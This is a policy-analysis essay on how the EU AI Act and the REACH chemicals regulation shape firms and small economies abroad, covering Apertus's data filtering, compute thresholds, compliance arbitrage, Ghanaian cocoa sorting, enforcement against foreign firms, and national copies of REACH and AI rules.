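Apertus is the clearest case of a lab outside the EU changing its training data with the AI Act in mind. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to make the models comply with the data provisions of the Act "and similar regulations". Website owners can tell crawlers what not to copy in a file called robots.txt. The team took the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text, and collected the robots.txt files that were still online in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers,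 they deleted that site's text from every crawl back to 2013. They kept sites without a file. The deletions removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

Besides respecting opt-outs, the team replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers and removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages. It also trained the models so that they could not easily repeat long passages word for word.

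Because these choices were made in training, they apply to every copy of Apertus, whether it is used in Lyon or Jakarta. But it is unclear how much the AI Act changed by itself. EPFL's *Apertus* also mentions Swiss data protection and copyright law, and the team presents respect for website owners as a goal in its own right. A public lab that gives its models away also has no sales to lose, so compliance costs it less than it would cost a company. The team also had help that most university groups lack, since its advisers included two people from Vischer, a Swiss law firm.

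The Swiss have also done the paperwork. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, gives 14 July 2026 as the date the institute placed the models on the EU market. The institute states that it has not signed the EU's code of practice, though it publishes a code of practice document of its own. It left the Commission's standard wording in the field for the authorised representative and named nobody. An open-source provider does not need a representative, so the omission is probably lawful.

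AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) gave the first version's summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest marks in the group's initial research. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's summaries have scored between C+ and D+. In August, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave version 1.5's summary a C and a C+ because the institute had said that it used crawlers but gave no details. By December its grades had risen to B+ and A+.

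Firms that build on Apertus also depend on how the Swiss handle requests to delete personal data. According to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's output is not filtered. The developers instead update their data filters and release new weights at least twice a year, and urge users to download them every six months. AI Singapore's version of Apertus uses weights from September 2025, so until AI Singapore rebuilds it, it will still contain anything the Swiss have removed since then.

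AI Singapore says it chose the training data for SEA-LION v4.8 to improve particular languages and skills, and it doesn't mention opt-outs when describing that data. It probably doesn't have to, because it did too little training of its own to count as a new provider. The threshold is about a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, so the threshold is at least 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

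A common rule of thumb for training is six operations for each token and each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model that it uses for that token). AI Singapore trained its smaller model, with 3 billion active parameters, on 150 billion tokens:

6 × 3 billion × 150 billion = 2.7 × 10^21 operations.

The larger model had 12 billion active parameters but was trained on only 33.5 billion tokens, which works out to 2.4 × 10^21 floating-point operations. The later training stage adds little to either model's total, so both are below a tenth of the threshold. AI Singapore would therefore need neither a training summary nor a representative for these models, even if thousands of Europeans downloaded them. If it did cross the threshold, it would have to report only the data it had added, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training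 Data* explains.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trains its Falcon models from scratch, but there is little sign so far that EU law has influenced them. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) reports that the largest model was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The team published 600 billion tokens of its web data, more than most companies disclose, but it did so before the AI Act existed and in the name of open science. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a licence based on the permissive Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy added.

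Both releases came before August 2025, so the institute has until August 2027 to publish summaries for them if it keeps them on the EU market. AIAL lists no summary for Falcon and doesn't count one as missing. Its August count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), left out models with the 2027 deadline. Summaries for the older Falcon models next year would be much better evidence of the Act's influence than anything the institute has published so far.

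### When a university lab loses its exclusions

The research exclusion covers a university lab while it trains and tests a model. It is unlikely to apply after the lab publicly releases a model that anyone may use for any purpose. The Swiss institute EPFL allows commercial use of Apertus under its licence, and it did not claim that the model was only for research when it gave a date for placing it on the EU market.

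After release, the open-source exemptions apply, though BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that the lab must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

A lab can lose these exemptions by charging for its model. Under the Act's preamble, paid support can count as charging, and so can collecting users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Anyone who wants to download Apertus 1.5 has to share an email address and username with its Swiss developers, who should therefore be able to explain how they use those details. Licence restrictions can also end the exemptions. Apertus and Falcon 2 both come with an acceptable use policy, which probably doesn't affect the exemptions if it forbids only dangerous uses.

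A free model can also lose its exemptions as its training grows, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and has trained on 17 trillion tokens, which makes about 7 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Another 7 trillion tokens would take it past the threshold. Its Swiss developers would then have to test it for systemic risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU.

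## Do firms leave, relocate or use exemptions to avoid the rules?

Compliance arbitrage means arranging sales, location or product so that a stricter rule does not apply. A mild and legal case would be the Swiss developers of Apertus stopping training just short of 10^25 operations, which would keep their model outside the EU's rules on systemic risk. Selling an unregistered chemical and hoping that no inspector notices is not compliance arbitrage, because the rule applies and the seller is breaking it.

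Firms have four lawful ways to avoid the rules. Whether these methods defeat the law's purpose depends mostly on where the harm it was meant to prevent would occur.

| Response | Fits the law's purpose when | Defeats it when |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the strict market | The product was dangerous | A safe product disappears because the paperwork cost too much |
| Sell non-compliant output to other buyers | Lawmakers wanted to protect only people inside the market | The harm is abroad or global |
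| Move development or production | Lawmakers wanted to protect workers and residents near the plant | The goods or results come back to the strict market |
| Keep within an exemption or threshold | Lawmakers exempted small or contained uses on purpose | A firm rearranges a large activity to look like a small one |

### Substances that disappeared

REACH's drafters wanted firms to replace the most dangerous chemicals with safer ones. In ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), companies said that restrictions pushed them most strongly to substitute, followed by authorisation, under which a firm needs permission to go on using a listed substance after a set date. They saw little financial reward in switching. ECHA cautions that it mainly contacted firms applying for authorisations and their customers, so the answers don't represent industry as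 a whole. But applicants wanted to keep using a substance, which makes their account of the rules pushing them to substitute more believable.

By 2015 the authorisation list contained 31 substances, and the European Commission had received no applications for about half of them. Some users had presumably found substitutes, while others may have stopped using the substances only in the EU, where authorisation is required. A plating shop outside the EU needs no permission, and its finished parts can enter the EU unless a separate restriction covers them. Both outcomes result in no application, so the number of missing applications doesn't show how common each was.

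Companies also dropped substances because of cost. In 2013 they failed to register 933 substances that they had planned to register, but they registered 828 that they had not planned to. The two figures nearly cancel out, so they are better evidence of how inaccurate the plans were than of how many products were lost. Companies may also have registered some of the 933 by the final deadline in 2018. They dropped low-margin speciality chemicals, products near the end of their sales life and products with an undesirable hazard profile. Only the loss of the hazardous products is a success for REACH. Shortly before the 2018 deadline, Pharma Intelligence's *Never Mind IUCLID* reported that small firms were considering cutting products or output to avoid registering, but this is weak evidence that they did so.

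Trade data are more useful than surveys for measuring exits by foreign suppliers. Iodice and Reverdy (2025), in *Protection or Protectionism*, matched new EU technical rules on products with the import records of French firms. After a new rule, the quantity these firms bought from partners outside the EU fell by 4.3%. Firms became 1.3 percentage points more likely to stop importing from such a partner and 2.6 points less likely to start. Imports from suppliers with harmonised rules rose. The Penang survey, in which 1.8% of firms had changed markets, could not detect the loss of new suppliers, which was twice the loss of existing ones. An exporter in a small economy may leave the EU market without deciding to, because a French buyer chose a supplier in Poland. The shift was weaker where buyer and supplier had invested in working with each other.

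Chakraborty (2014) found that exports rose when technical rules on azo dyes affected the Indian leather and textile industries, most of all among upper-middle-sized and large firms. Productive firms with good raw materials were less likely to exit.

### Exemptions and what inspectors found

REACH lets firms use a new substance in research on products and processes without registering it first. Use of this exemption had grown gradually by 2015, but large companies accounted for more than 80% of it and German companies for 39%, so it was not mainly a way for small exporters to avoid registration.

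Polymers, the long molecules in plastics, are exempt from registration, but the monomers used to make them are not. Intermediates, which factories turn into other substances, need only a short registration if kept under strictly controlled conditions. National inspectors checked monomers and intermediates in 2019, and ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) gives the results. Eleven monomers were unregistered and 56 were registered. Of 226 intermediates, 32 did not qualify for the short registration and 44 lacked the required controls. These are breaches or errors rather than arbitrage, but they show what can happen when firms decide for themselves that they qualify for lighter rules.

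Whether importers use the one-tonne threshold to avoid registration is harder to judge. ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025) reports that inspectors checked 1,211 imported substances for registration in 2024 and that 408 of them (34%) did not need it, for example because the importer brought in less than a tonne a year. Many importers would order small amounts anyway, so evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of importers just under one tonne and a gap just above it.

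Of the 803 substances that needed registration, 18% were non-compliant, nearly always because nobody had registered them. The non-compliance rate varied widely by country of origin.

| Origin | Substances needing registration | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 80 | 48% |
| Britain | 89 | 28% |
| India | 54 | 19% |
| China | 299 | 16% |
| United States | 61 | 7% |

ECHA thinks many substances in mixtures are unregistered probably because companies in the exporting countries don't know the EU's requirements. That explanation fits Britain poorly, because its firms worked under REACH until the end of 2020. When Britain left REACH, customers in Ireland or Belgium that bought from British firms became importers, and some may never have noticed that they now had to register. Inspectors again used customs data to pick their targets, so none of these rates applies to all imports.

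### Did chemical production move?

REACH gives producers a reason to leave the EU, because only factories inside the EU have to register the tonnes they sell outside it. Purnhagen argues more generally that if firms are unwilling or unable to adopt EU standards, leaving the EU market may become more attractive than complying worldwide, and firms may move production to places with lower compliance costs. Purnhagen bases this warning on legal analysis and does not count how many factories have moved.

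The share of REACH registrations held by EU manufacturers has fallen, which suggests more imports, according to the European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, a trade association's summary of the European Chemicals Agency's June 2026 report. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) puts importers and only representatives at 81% of registrations, though EU manufacturers still make 45% of those for new substances. The report covers 2021 to 2025, just after Brexit made British manufacturers foreign to the EU, so part of the decline probably reflects British factories that did not move. High energy prices in Europe could also explain some of it.

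The European chemical industry complains about the burden of regulation, but two figures it has given don't show that any plant moved. Dhumal, reporting for Reuters, cites a claim by Cefic, the industry's lobby group, that up to 10% of a chemical firm's capital spending in Europe goes on regulatory compliance. BASF told Reuters that 250 of its employees handle nothing but REACH paperwork. Cefic and BASF both have an interest in lighter rules. Cefic's figure is a maximum and covers all regulation, and BASF employs more than 100,000 people, so its REACH staff are about 0.25% of its workforce.

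EU producers can sell to less strict markets without moving. They may export many chemicals that the EU bans or severely restricts at home, provided they notify the authorities, who inform the importing country. According to Indian Chemical News' *ECHA reports sharp drop in hazardous chemical trade in 2024*, exports of pesticides under this system rose from 173,000 to 232,000 tonnes in 2024, after two years of decline. These sales are consistent with a law meant to protect Europeans, but they expose farm workers in other countries to the risk.

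### Two kinds of cocoa in Ghana

The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, is a clearer test of whether firms avoid rules by selling to other buyers, because most of the harm it addresses occurs outside Europe. It bars cocoa, soy, beef and other goods from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 2020. Importers have to give the location of every plot the goods came from. After two postponements, the main rules are due to apply from 30 December 2026.

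Weber, in *Environmental Supply Chain Regulations in a Changing Market Environment*, studied its effect on Ghana, which sent 59% of its cocoa exports to the EU in 2019. If the EU could change production anywhere by closing its market, it should be able to do so in Ghana. Weber held 51 interviews with farmers, traders, officials and campaigners in Brussels and Ghana in 2023 and 2024.

All Ghanaian cocoa passes through one state body, COCOBOD, which has built a system to trace beans to the farm. The system sorts cocoa into "sustainable", which complies with the EU rule and goes to Europe, and "conventional", which goes to other buyers. The records that prove a bag complies also help keep it separate, which lowered the cost of running two supply chains (F in the earlier calculation). The state paid much of that cost.

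Suppose that 75 of every 100 tonnes exported come from land with no recent clearing. European buyers need 59, so they can fill all their orders from the 75, and the 25 from recently cleared land can go elsewhere without any farmer changing anything. The regulation would put pressure on farmers only if the compliant supply fell below European demand, or if European buyers paid more for it. They don't have to pay more, and the lack of a premium was one of the main complaints in the interviews. Several people also told Weber that traders were already looking for new markets.

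Weber's interviews took place before the rule applied, so they don't show how much cocoa has changed destination, and people who face a costly rule have reason to say they will sell elsewhere. The sorting system is firmer evidence because it already exists. Weber also found that COCOBOD had planned the tracing before the EU acted, and that the regulation mostly sped it up.

The regulation's stated aims are to minimise the EU's contribution to deforestation and thereby to reduce deforestation worldwide. Sorting achieves the first aim, since Europeans no longer eat chocolate from newly cleared land, but it does little for the second. EU officials gave Weber different accounts of which aim mattered more.

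Ghana and the EU also disagreed about what a forest is. Ghanaian policy treats clearing as deforestation only if it is illegal, which mainly means inside reserves. A farmer can therefore obey national law and still grow beans that the EU refuses. Weber saw no sign that Ghana would change its law. But *EU commends Ghana on cocoa traceability ahead of deforestation law* (Asante, 2026) reports that the Forestry Commission now has a map of the country's forests in 2020 that uses the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's definition. Ghana can apply that definition to cocoa bound for Europe and its own to everything else.

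### What would an AI lab gain by moving?

An AI lab has less to gain from moving than a chemical plant does. REACH duties depend on where a firm makes a substance, while AI Act duties depend mostly on where a firm sells a system or where people use its output. A lab that moves from Paris to Singapore still has its duties if it keeps its European customers, and it may also need a representative in the EU. A lab in Paris that sells only in Asia has few duties under the Act because it places nothing on the EU market.

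Without the rule on output, an employer in Lyon could avoid the Act by sending its job applications to a contractor in Penang, which would run the CV-sorting program on its own servers and send back a ranked list. The high-risk system would never enter the EU, but applicants in Lyon would face the same risk of unfair rejection. The Act's preamble describes this kind of outsourcing and gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the rule. Its passage on copyright has a similar aim, that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by training a model under weaker copyright standards.

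Other laws depend more on location. Copyright law usually applies where the copying takes place, so Singapore's exception for data analysis is attractive to a lab that trains there and sells in Asia. Small states do promote themselves as places to develop AI. When the Swiss government decided in February 2025 against a general AI law on the EU's model, one of its stated aims was to strengthen Switzerland as a location for innovation. But lighter rules at home don't reduce the cost of selling a high-risk system in the EU, and the Swiss developers of Apertus still filtered their data with EU law in mind.

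Nobody keeps a register of AI labs like ECHA's register of chemicals, so nobody has counted the labs that have moved because of regulation. Where a company incorporates also depends on tax, investors and the supply of engineers, which makes a single founder's explanation hard to check. Market withdrawals and delayed releases are much better documented. GovAI found that 11% of large labs' releases were late or missing in the EU, and apps disappeared from Google's store after the GDPR. The survey of small European developers, probably by a trade association with an interest in the result, is weaker evidence of leaving, because a firm that removes a feature is still in the market.

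Exemptions will probably matter more than relocation. A provider may conclude that a system in a sensitive field such as hiring is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow task, like putting CVs into a standard format, but the provider must document its reasons. A program that ranks applicants cannot qualify, because it profiles people. As with chemical intermediates, the firm makes the first judgement. Inspectors, who could often visit the factory, found about one intermediate in seven in the wrong category. It will be easier to tell whether firms exploit the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027, because a burst of first sales that autumn would suggest that firms were rushing to avoid the rules.

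### A supplier with nothing in Europe to seize

Inspectors can check chemicals at the border. Customs can hold a suspect shipment, and the responsible authority has four working days to ask customs to keep holding it. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that nearly all the non-compliant goods inspectors caught before release were either kept out or corrected before entry. Most registration checks in 2024 took place after the goods had entered, but authorities could still reach the importers, which had addresses and bank accounts in the EU.

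Rules can be hard to enforce against a foreign software firm, because its product doesn't pass through customs and courts generally don't collect another country's administrative fines. Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU, built a facial recognition database from pictures on the web. In 2022 the French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it 20 million euros under the GDPR. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority imposed another 30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority also said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which suggests it expected little from the fine alone. The AI Act now bans building such databases by indiscriminate scraping, but the ban doesn't make fines easier to collect.

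Authorities have more power over the people in the EU who deal with a foreign firm than over the firm itself. They can order an importer to stop selling a system or, if there is a serious risk and nothing else works, have a website blocked. A Dutch bank that gets credit scores from a company in Ho Chi Minh City, for example, has a licence to protect and a supervisor that can question it. This approach works best for products sold to businesses and worst for free tools that people use directly and for open models, which Europeans can keep downloading from servers abroad.

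Regulators also do not always use the powers they have. *Catch them ‘cause you can* (2024), by ClientEarth, a group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, reports that the European Commission confirmed it had never withdrawn a REACH authorisation because a firm broke its terms. In the 2019 checks, inspectors found 180 non-compliant substances and imposed 17 fines.

Clearview could ignore its fines partly because it sells mainly to American police forces and had little European business to lose. The firm in Penang has customers in Lyon, and if an inspector asks them for the papers, the firm could lose the sales that brought it under the Act.

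## Do small economies copy the foreign rule at home?

European authorities have little power over a firm with no presence in Europe, but the firm's own government can inspect and fine it. If that government copies a European rule, the rule covers every firm in the country, including those that have never exported. Since 2007, several governments have written their own versions of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, and some are now deciding how much of the AI Act to adopt.

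### What copying saves and costs

Copying the foreign rule can spare exporters a second set of tests. If a country requires a toxicity test that differs from the European one, a firm that sells in both places pays for both. Copying also raises costs for rivals that sell only at home, which is why exporters support stricter domestic rules in Vogel's California effect. A government may also hope that the EU will accept its approvals in return, which is more likely if their rules match.

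Most of the cost of copying a foreign rule falls on firms that never export. For a chemicals law, the state also needs toxicologists, inspectors and a database. *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022) reports that Vietnam reformed its chemicals law in 2007 and by 2020 had still not finished listing the chemicals in use there.

In an invented example, 40 firms in a small country make chemicals and ten of them sell to the EU. The home law requires tests that cost each firm 20,000 euros, and registration under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, costs 50,000. Exporters therefore pay 70,000 and the others 20,000. If the government replaces its own tests with a copy of REACH and accepts the files that exporters already have, the ten exporters save 200,000 euros in total. The other 30 firms each pay 30,000 more, or 900,000 in total. At these costs, copying lowers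 the industry's total bill only if more than 60% of the firms export to the EU.

The calculation leaves out the benefit to workers and customers, which may be the best reason for a stricter law. It also leaves out a cheaper option, in which the government would accept a European file from any firm that has one and let the others continue with the old tests. Exporters would save the same 200,000 euros and no one would pay more, but people at home would be no safer.

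### Seventy-eight exporting countries

Cha and Koo (2020), in *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, asked which countries moved their chemical rules closer to REACH, the European chemicals law, and why. They followed 78 exporting countries from 1995 to 2017 and rated the similarity of each country's rules to REACH on a five-step scale. They tested three explanations of how a policy spreads: regular contact with the EU, competition for export markets, and membership of shared intergovernmental institutions.

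They used a random-effects ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between the steps. For each step k, the model in its general form is

log (odds that a country is above step k) = b × x + u − c(k).

Here x is a characteristic such as the amount of contact with the EU, b is its effect, u is the country's own lasting tendency towards strict or lax rules, and c(k) is the difficulty of getting past step k. If a country has a 20% chance of being above a certain step, its odds are 1 to 4. If a one-unit increase in x doubles the odds, they become 1 to 2, and the chance rises to 33%. The model assumes x has the same effect on the odds at every step, but a government might need little contact with the EU to draw up a list of chemicals and a great deal to set up full registration.

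Cha and Koo found strong statistical support for the effects of contact and export competition, but the effect of shared institutions was not significant. Institutions may still matter, because if nearly every country in the sample belonged to the same ones, membership could hardly explain why some copied REACH and others did not.

The two positive findings are associations, and causation could run both ways, since a government already planning a law like REACH has good reason to consult the EU often. Countries that sell a lot to Europe also tend to have more contact with it, so the effects of trade and contact are hard to separate. The EU adopted REACH in December 2006, so about half of the period came before there was a finished law to copy. A law can also resemble REACH closely even if inspectors barely enforce it.

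A country could oppose a foreign rule and still copy it later. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), 36 countries raised 329 concerns about REACH, though that total presumably counts complaints repeated at several meetings more than once. South Korea supported American criticism of the REACH draft in 2003 and passed its own version of the law ten years later.

### Complaints at the World Trade Organization

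Pasquier's dissertation gives the fullest account of how the EU dealt with these complaints. The American government lobbied hard against REACH while the EU was drafting it. Secretary of State Colin Powell signed a cable warning embassies about the regulation, and American diplomats urged countries that depended on exports to the EU, including Malaysia, to join the campaign. Fourteen countries issued a joint statement asking the EU to regulate according to risk.

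The EU responded by inviting other governments to comment on the draft online in 2003, and it kept considering their comments after the deadline. It also explained the law point by point to the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade. In July 2004 Singapore told the committee, on behalf of Southeast Asian countries, that requirements that looked neutral could discriminate in practice because foreign suppliers would find them harder to meet. It asked for easier access to data for small and non-EU firms and for a guarantee that nobody would have to test a substance twice. The EU rejected a single registration per substance as unworkable but encouraged companies to file together, and the final law requires them to.

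No country brought a formal case. Pasquier argues that this diplomacy gave REACH enough time to take effect, and that companies that had paid to comply then became more willing to accept similar rules elsewhere. On this view, market size was necessary but not sufficient, and theories like Bradford's give too little weight to political strategy.

The committee's minutes do show a change of tone. By 2004 China, Taiwan, Chile and Thailand were thanking the EU for its openness, although several still had objections. But diplomats offer thanks easily, and a government that expects to lose has reason to be polite. A single successful law also doesn't reveal what would have happened without the diplomacy. Pasquier's brief review of the laws that followed leaves each country's politics to later research, but it does establish that a wave of new chemical laws came soon after REACH.

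### Did exporters ask for the rule?

If export competition drives copying, exporters should lobby for it. In *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, Heyen (2012) tested this on American chemical producers. They seemed likely to support rules like REACH, the EU regulation, because their industry is global, the EU is an attractive market and REACH applies to imports. Heyen studied the companies' testimony to Congress and their associations' positions, and emailed questions to Dow Chemical. REACH had some influence on the American debate, but the producers were not pushing for similar rules. Heyen concluded that the business case was too weak.

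Figures in Heyen's notes suggest why. American chemical production was worth about 584 billion euros in 2010. Sales to the EU were roughly 35 billion, and about half of those would fall under REACH. A law like REACH at home would have extended the burden from about 3% of the industry's output to all of it. The 3% figure is rough because its sources define the industry differently.

In a July 2013 follow-up, *REACH hardly reaching into US chemicals regulation reform*, Heyen looked at a new bipartisan bill. The bill required the Environmental Protection Agency to sort chemicals into high and low priority and to consider data already submitted in other jurisdictions. But it set no minimum data requirement and did not shift the burden of proof to producers. The industry, which had opposed every earlier bill, welcomed this one.

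In 2016 Congress passed a reform that grew out of that bill. Pasquier counts it among the changes REACH set off, because most large American companies had by then built systems to comply with REACH and had grown more comfortable with strict rules. The companies gave other reasons. A DuPont executive told the Senate that separate bans by states and customers were making business uncertain, and a stronger federal law would override many state rules. Even the Democrats' stricter bills had not proposed an American version of REACH. Heyen's reading fits the content of the law better, although REACH may have made companies less afraid of reform.

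The American result doesn't apply directly to a small trading economy, where the share of output that already has to meet REACH can be much higher than 3%. Exporters there have more to gain from a common rule and fewer domestic rivals to oppose them.

### South Korea and Turkey

South Korea, which has a larger economy than most in this field but depends heavily on exports, passed its chemical registration law, usually called K-REACH, in 2013. The law followed two disasters. Sasso (2013), in *Public pressure gets the job done*, an account for the Environmental Defense Fund, describes how a chemical used in humidifiers killed 18 people and, nearly a year later, an accident at a chemical plant injured thousands. *Policy convergence between Korea and the European Union* (2015) finds that trade and these accidents both contributed to the law. This weakens the explanation that Korea copied the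 rule only because of its exports, since the accidents gave the government a reason to act even if Korea had sold nothing to Europe.

The law adopts the principle of "no data, no market" with local changes. Dieter Drohmann, who advises companies on chemicals law, lists several in European Coatings' *Trend towards tighter chemical regulations in Korea*. Polymers need registration unless the authorities accept that they are of low concern, whereas REACH exempts them. A substance exported from Korea and then re-imported needs a new registration. The rules on only representatives are also tighter. The ministry confirms the appointment in writing, and the representative must enter each importer it covers in the official system, which makes it harder for importers to claim coverage they don't have, as some have done in Europe.

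Korea has since relaxed part of the law. New substances originally needed registration from 0.1 tonnes a year, a tenth of the European threshold. In January 2025 the government raised the Korean threshold to one tonne, according to CIRS's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations*.

A company can use the same studies to register a chemical in Europe and in Korea, but it has to buy the right to use them again. Korean registrants have bought much of their data from the European consortia that paid for the studies. Kelly reports in *The global value of substance data* that European data holders ran into many complications in these negotiations. Korean firms complained too. Enviliance's *South Korea Promulgates Latest Revision of K-REACH* explains that the law had left companies to work out the price of joint registration, which led to excessive claims and disputes. A November 2025 revision added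 cost-sharing rules and a mediation procedure.

Turkey copied REACH in two steps. Heyen notes that its earlier rules used the European threshold of one tonne but required hazard data only above 1,000 tonnes, and only if the data already existed. KKDIK, the regulation that replaced them in December 2017, follows REACH in most details. Turkey had less choice than South Korea because it is a candidate for EU membership and has a customs union with the EU that commits it to aligning its product rules.

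Turkey also copied the hardest part of REACH, getting competitors to file together. Registrants of the same substance need two contracts, one on sharing data and one on registering jointly (Mondaq, *Data Sharing Agreements Regarding Registration of Chemicals*). Many groups could not agree on a lead company. The authorities therefore let firms file temporary registrations individually until 30 September 2026 (TKSD, the Turkish chemical industry association, *Registration of Chemical Substances under the KKDIK Regulation*). A firm could also use this route if it thought the letter of access was too expensive (EcoMundo, *KKDIK*). The first deadline for full registration is 31 December 2026, for the largest volumes and the most dangerous substances (National Law Review). Two more deadlines follow in 2028 and 2030.

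When a country copies a foreign law, its exporters gain no legal standing in the foreign market. A Turkish factory that has registered a chemical in Turkey still needs an importer or an only representative to register it in the EU.

### Switzerland and Great Britain

Switzerland uses the EU's chemicals register but has not copied the duty to register. A firm must notify the Swiss authorities before it markets a new substance. Since the beginning of 2022, a substance has counted as new if nobody has registered it under EU REACH, according to *New substances* (2023) from the Swiss environment office (FOEN). The European registration must also be a full one and cover at least the same tonnage band (Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals, *New substance*). If European companies have registered a solvent only for up to ten tonnes a year, a Swiss firm that wants to sell 30 tonnes in Switzerland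 has to notify the authorities.

This is the cheaper option from the invented example, and it suits a country whose chemicals mostly come from or go to the EU. But it makes the country dependent on decisions made elsewhere. If the last European registrant gives up a low-volume additive because the paperwork is too expensive, the additive becomes a new substance in Switzerland without any Swiss decision. Recognition is also one-way, since a Swiss notification does not let a firm sell in the EU.

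Great Britain kept the text of REACH when it left the EU but lost access to the registration data. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had European registrations, but the British regulator received none of the information, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the environment ministry. The copied law therefore required companies to register everything again. Defra put the cost at about 2 billion pounds, within a range of 1.3 to 3.3 billion, or roughly 100,000 pounds per substance. Most of that money would have bought no new knowledge. According to Defra's impact assessment, the cost comes from companies having to buy access to data that the European agency already held. A letter of access bought for the EU does not automatically transfer to Great Britain, as Labcorp's *UK-REACH Planning* notes.

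The UK government first postponed the deadline for full registration files. According to HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*, British companies with European registrations could keep selling their chemicals after they sent in basic details. The full files are now due between October 2029 and October 2031. According to a UK Parliament paper, this is the third extension since Brexit.

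In March 2026 the government also reduced the information the files must contain. Companies will submit conclusions about a substance's hazards, such as that it damages the eyes, instead of the underlying studies, and the regulator can ask for more later. Britain will start from EU decisions and depart from them only for compelling reasons. Nearly 90% of the large and medium-sized businesses that answered the consultation thought the lighter hazard requirements would not reduce protection, but most campaign groups disagreed. Some companies also doubted that they could legally take conclusions from the European agency's website without paying the study's owner.

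Industry would have preferred the Swiss solution. In *Alignment on REACH bans, authorisations and restrictions alone won't save UK-EU chemicals trade*, BASA, the adhesives industry's association, objects that companies must still register substances separately in Britain even if they are already fully registered in the EU.

| | What it adopted | Use of an EU REACH file |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Its own registration law, modelled on REACH | New file; rights to the studies must be bought |
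| Turkey | A close copy of REACH | New file; data-sharing agreement with co-registrants |
| Switzerland | Notification of new substances only | A full EU registration is enough, up to its tonnage band |
| Great Britain | The text of REACH | New file, but hazard conclusions replace full data |

Under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a safety study that follows agreed methods in one participating country is valid in the others, so laboratories do not have to repeat it. Singapore and Malaysia take part although they are not OECD members. When a company cannot reuse a file, it is usually because someone else owns the data or because no rule lets the regulator rely on another regulator's register.

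### What small economies have done about AI

Norway and Iceland are the only countries in this group that adopt the AI Act itself. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. They can comment on such laws while the EU drafts them but have no vote. An act binds them once a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement and they put it into national law. They may refuse, but the EU could then suspend the related part of the agreement. Norway's government published a draft law for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force in summer 2026. It mainly wanted Norwegian companies to work under the same rules as their competitors in the single market. Once the law is in force, a Norwegian supplier will count as a European one and need no authorised representative.

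The Swiss government plans to change existing laws sector by sector instead of passing a general law like the EU's AI Act. It wants wider rules only on matters such as data protection, and would leave the rest to voluntary commitments by industry. In February 2025 it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it signed the following month. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention mainly binds public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each country decide how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The government aims to promote innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust. It asked for a draft law, ready for public consultation, by the end of 2026.

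The other governments range from guidance to a law with risk levels much like the EU's.

| | Taken from abroad | Not adopted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Principles and test methods matched to American and ISO frameworks | A general AI law | Better to understand the risks before making binding rules |
| New Zealand | The OECD's AI principles | A separate AI law | Existing laws already apply, and new ones could slow the use of AI |
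| Israel | The OECD's principles; the Council of Europe convention, signed in 2024 | One law for all sectors | Risks differ by sector, and innovation needs room |
| Taiwan | The idea of classifying AI by risk | Direct duties on companies backed by fines | Balance between innovation and rights |
| Vietnam | Risk levels, conformity assessment, duties on foreign suppliers | Much of the AI Act's detail | Develop a domestic industry while controlling risks |

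Singapore has done the most without legislating. Its regulator published a voluntary governance framework in 2019 and has since added versions for generative AI and AI agents. Singapore also offers AI Verify, a set of software tests and process checks that a company can run on its own system. Officials have published "crosswalks" showing which AI Verify checks correspond to parts of the American risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company can use a crosswalk to reuse its paperwork, but no foreign regulator has to accept the result.

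New Zealand's AI strategy of July 2025 relies on privacy, consumer and human rights laws that apply whatever technology a company uses. Israel's AI policy of December 2023 has each regulator handle AI in its own sector, mainly through guidance and standards rather than new statutes. Both countries export much of what they produce, and both leave exporters to handle the foreign rule themselves. Firms that sell only at home avoid the cost of complying with it, but people harmed by AI must rely on older laws.

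Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. It sets out principles and instructs ministries to develop risk categories and review their own laws, so its effect on companies depends on what the ministries do next.

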